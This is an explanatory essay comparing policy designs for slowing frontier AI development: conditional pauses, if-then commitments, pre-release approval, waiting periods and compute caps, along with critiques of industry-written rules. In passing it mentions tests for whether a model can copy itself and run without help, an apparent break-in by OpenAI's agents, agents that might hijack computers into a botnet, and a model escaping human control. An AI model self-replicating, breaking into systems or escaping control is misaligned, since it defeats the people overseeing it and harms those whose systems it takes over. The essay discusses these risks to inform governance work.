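One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate week argued for a pause that would start only when a model failed a test. Evaluators might check whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without help. If the model completed 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, the developer would have to stop improving its capabilities until they could show that the danger wouldn't arise.

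A later pause would let researchers study stronger models first, which an immediate halt would not. There would also be clearer evidence of danger by then, so people might accept a longer pause. A later pause would be easier to pass into law, because most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing.

The risk is that the pause starts too late. The contributor proposed setting a low trigger, such as stopping once a model passed any ten of a list of warning tests. An opponent replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that waited for a warning would have nothing ready when it came. That is a good reason to write the rules early, but it doesn't require developers to stop before the trigger is met.

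The faster models improve, the lower the trigger must be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, evaluators test every three months, and halting work takes another month. If models gain five points a month, one that scores just below the trigger will gain 20 points in the four months before work stops, so the trigger can't be higher than 80. If AI doubles the pace of research, the gain is 40 points and the trigger has to drop to 60.

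*AI Breakout Time*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a time-based threshold for permitted models. They would have to be weak enough that a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least a set period to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. Regulators could lower the permitted capability level when better tools shortened that period. This handles accelerating progress much better than a fixed score does, although someone would have to estimate how long the work would take.

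#### How companies used the idea

AI companies adopted conditional pauses in the form of *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company commits to having specific safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if necessary until they are. For example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure ordinary users had no easy way to get that help.

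People can agree to such a commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is close. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks, and 16 companies had said they would produce something similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three frameworks had conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

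In 2025 some models began to approach these thresholds. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic added protections against weapons misuse and theft when it released Claude Opus 4. This is roughly how if-then commitments should work, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and did not need to stop. But the companies set the thresholds and judged the results themselves. Newman and colleagues think government, academics and civil society should help decide what is "safe enough".

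A company that pauses alone may simply fall behind. *Coordinated Pausing*, the paper behind Jonas Schuett's 2023 proposal, deals with this in five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work.
3. Other developers hear about the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and prepare safeguards.
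5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet a set standard.

In one version, the developers agree to let a single auditor test all their models. In another, the law requires them to run the tests and pause. The second version avoids the biggest obstacle to a private agreement, which is that competitors may violate antitrust law by agreeing to pause.

#### How they loosened it

Without a law or a joint agreement, competition weakened companies' safety commitments. 80,000 Hours criticises OpenAI's 2025 clause about less careful competitors, but the clause does require the company to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than its competitor's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy went further, because the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

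Both changes are understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may achieve very little, but together they make each company's restraint depend on the least careful company. If one developer that never made a commitment released a dangerous model, the others could cite it as their reason to continue. The commitments still name hazards and triggers, but the default is now to continue when companies are closely matched, as they usually are.

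### Approval before release

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before anyone can fly in them. He proposes that outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks he names, and that the government be able to block a model's release if the results show an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to report serious incidents promptly, and the government could reverse an approval.

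The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Competition might make private testers faster and better, but developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient one, so the inspections would be very important.

*Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, similarly calls for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models and no public release for those that fail. Companies can currently choose whether to submit their models to CAISI.

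This design is more definite than a general pause because the government would decide on one model at a time. However, the government would have to say what level of risk is unacceptable, and the comparison with aircraft fails on this point. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, notes that aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. For AI companies, it gives an illustrative limit of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

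The AI Futures Project reaches that figure by assuming that going at full speed through the most dangerous period would carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that the best regulation America could manage alone would reduce it to about 40%. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of avoiding disaster after *n* months would be:

0.99<sup>3*n*</sup>

This falls to 60% after about 17 months, which gives the 40% risk. After three years at the same monthly limit, the total risk would be about 66%. So a monthly limit alone can't make development safe. The regulator would also need to limit the total risk or keep lowering the monthly limit, and either would eventually require a halt unless the risk fell.

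Nobody can measure existential risk to the nearest percentage point. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several outside assessors with employee-level access to the companies. It considers this the ideal system if governments could run it well, but one of its members thinks they can't yet. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that no one knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve.

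He also objects that approval can come too late. A company might discover a more efficient training method, and thieves might steal it, before there is a model to approve. Stopping only when a specific model looks dangerous is like braking at the edge of a cliff, which works only if the brakes are as good as the driver thinks.

### Pacing: Amodei's autumn essays

By September Amodei no longer thought it was enough to approve finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

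He wants every frontier company to have embedded outside evaluators, with roughly the same access as employees, to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and he asks democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also lists what an international agreement might include: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, shared testing, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general slowdown or temporary halt. He thinks a halt is unlikely soon because other countries would struggle to detect cheating. Because laws take time, he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

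#### The five principles of Part 2

Eleven weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles, which cover risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety standards that rise with capability. For a new frontier model, they would work roughly like this:

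- **Before training**, the company assesses the risks. The government can block the training if the company's safety and security don't match the capabilities it expects.
- **Before employees use the model**, the company assesses the risks again, and the government can block internal use as well.
- **For the next 60 to 90 days**, the company can't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can extend this period.
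- **Before release**, a government agency or licensed outsider tests the model, and the government can refuse permission.

Embedded evaluators would be present throughout. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The waiting period is the newest part and the easiest to check. It also has more effect when progress is fast. If a company produced a much better model every six months, a 75-day wait would keep its newest model out of capabilities research about 40% of the time. If automation cut the cycle to three months, that share would rise to over 80%. With a cycle of 75 days or less, each model would have a successor by the time researchers could use it.

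Amodei still rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that the first reason applies only if America stops alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The request is fair, because the case against such a pause would depend on the other two reasons, and Amodei's essay gives little support for his belief that AI can be built safely.

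#### Voluntary pacing so far

Anthropic's current actions are a small trial of this approach. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Its six-week delay to pre-training has a vague exit condition. Mynavi News reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security in January.

But Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means, as Tech Trenches complains. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from its 14-day ban on using new models. Much research improves both safety and capability, so the company has a lot of discretion.

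A law would help only if outsiders could enforce it. thezvi suspects that an unwilling company could game any requirements a regulator wrote for risk reports. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its real policy. He also thinks evaluators at the leading companies haven't received the full access that "employee-like" suggests, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. An adjudicator would run into the same resistance.

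### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project answered Amodei the next day. Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles and likes the waiting period. He also wants the government to be able to block training and releases. He expects bitter disputes over its decisions, but he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh their profits against public safety.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is necessary. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and he says little about international cooperation. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress. Because that is much longer than America's lead over China, he thinks America can't do it alone.

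His group's forecasting model suggests that Amodei's measures would buy little time:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. These are median results with wide uncertainty, from a model that assumes AI will greatly accelerate its own development. The estimate of two or three days is plausible even without that assumption, though Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

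So he still prefers to pause first, negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. An immediate pause would show China that America is serious. If America had to resume, it would also try to slow China down by other means.

This plan has a definite trigger and an exit if diplomacy fails, but by default the pause continues for as long as the talks do, and talks can drag on for years without succeeding or failing. A Chinese government that wanted to catch up could keep negotiating while American companies stayed paused, and never look determined to race. A deadline for the talks would solve this, though it would also give a government that wanted the pause to end a reason to wait. If the talks succeeded, the slowdown would be meant to last until people knew "with high confidence" how to build dangerous AI safely, but it's unclear how anyone would establish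 that.

#### Limiting how companies use their chips

The group has also designed restrictions that don't depend on judging a model's safety. One of its August proposals is a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their chips to serve customers. Auditors could check this fairly easily, but engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data beforehand.

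A milder rule would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, the company would have to publish the code and results from that 25%, with a few exceptions. It could still use that share to improve its models, but its competitors would get the improvements for free.

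Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a single cap that would let companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for capabilities research. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check. In their example, a company starts at 64%. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself extremely quickly, by about a year.

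They admit that a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting. Their cap is easy to measure but has no exit condition tied to safety, and mainly provides time to write one.

The Institute for Progress is less convinced of the danger but proposes something close to this design. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would first specify a threshold at which automated AI research poses a severe risk. If the research crossed it, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but think it will be impossible to do well unless governments prepare now. Much of that preparation, such as better ways to verify what companies are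 doing, would be useful under almost any of these designs.

### Do industry-designed rules serve the industry?

Many people distrust a slowdown designed by the leader of the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down.

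Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a small AI video company, goes further and says that such rules let established companies "close the club behind them", because those companies can afford huge legal teams and would help to write the requirements. He adds that Amodei spends pages on how to control AI and none on how to control the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a site that largely reposts other people's material, reports his views.

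The second complaint is partly wrong. Amodei's June proposal limits the blocking power to four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism, and in November he asked for a well-defined process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. These safeguards might not work, though. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could misuse safety judgements to punish a company it disliked, whereas a percentage cap on computing power treats every company alike.

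The first complaint is stronger against some rules than others. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and those that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for lawyers. A waiting period could help challengers, because the leader would have to hold back its best model while they caught up. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

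Approval standards are easier to shape in favor of established companies. If the law copied the tests and safeguards that Anthropic already uses, Anthropic would pass with little extra work, while a rival with a different but equally safe design might have to start again. Established companies could also ask for stricter standards whenever a challenger got close. Fist and colleagues' tests for a good policy include avoiding any regulator likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

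A company's proposal can be good whatever its motive, but the motive matters in deciding who should fill in the details. If people outside the industry set the thresholds and pay the evaluators, it matters much less that a chief executive suggested the rule.

### How the designs compare

The table applies the five questions to a typical version of each design. The speed limit is Amodei's waiting period, and the fixed-term pause simply expires after, say, two years. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause development for about that long, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, though Plan A has other conditions.

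| Design | Hazard | Trigger | Exit condition | Adjudicator | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended moratorium | Vague: advanced AI in general | Clear: the start date | None | None | The halt continues |
| Fixed-term pause | Vague: advanced AI in general | Clear: the start date | Clear: the end date | Hardly necessary | Development resumes |
| Conditional pause | Clear: named capabilities | Clear if a good test exists | Vague: "adequate" safeguards | Usually the developer | Work stays paused, unless rivals continue |
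| Approval before release | Clear: four named risks | Clear: a model above the compute threshold | Vague: no "unacceptable" risk | Clear: the government, using outside tests | Undecided: the law must say |
| Speed limit | Fairly clear: runaway AI research | Vague: "significantly greater" capabilities | Clear: 60 to 90 days, unless extended | Fairly clear: a qualified agency | The waiting period ends |

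An open-ended moratorium does worst on the five questions. A fixed-term pause does surprisingly well, but only because it ends on a known date, so nobody has to determine whether AI has become safer. The questions can show whether a rule is definite enough to apply, but not whether it would prevent a catastrophe.

Most of the vague entries are thresholds that nobody has written yet. If critics are right that no one can say what would make it safe to end a pause, a regulator deciding whether safeguards are adequate or a risk is acceptable lacks the same knowledge. If no advanced model could ever pass, mandatory approval would amount to a moratorium on releases.

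Even the speed limit, which ends on a set date, requires someone to decide when it begins. A company could divide one large improvement into five small ones and argue that none of the new models was *significantly* more capable than the last. Lifland's estimates assume the wait applies to every small improvement, so a looser rule would probably achieve even less.

The alternatives reduce the damage from a bad or missing threshold. If a regulator wrongly refuses one model, people can keep using earlier ones and the developer can change its design and apply again, whereas a general pause that lasts too long stops every developer. Deciding on one model at a time also gives regulators more practice, because they can compare what they expected from each model with what happened after its release.

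That practice is useful only if mistakes are survivable. A regulator that approves a model with a flaw in its cyber defences can order a repair, but it can't learn from approving one that permanently escapes human control. Guarding against that hazard by approving models one at a time requires nearly as much confidence as ending a pause, and the regulator would have to gain that confidence while a company was waiting to sell a finished model.
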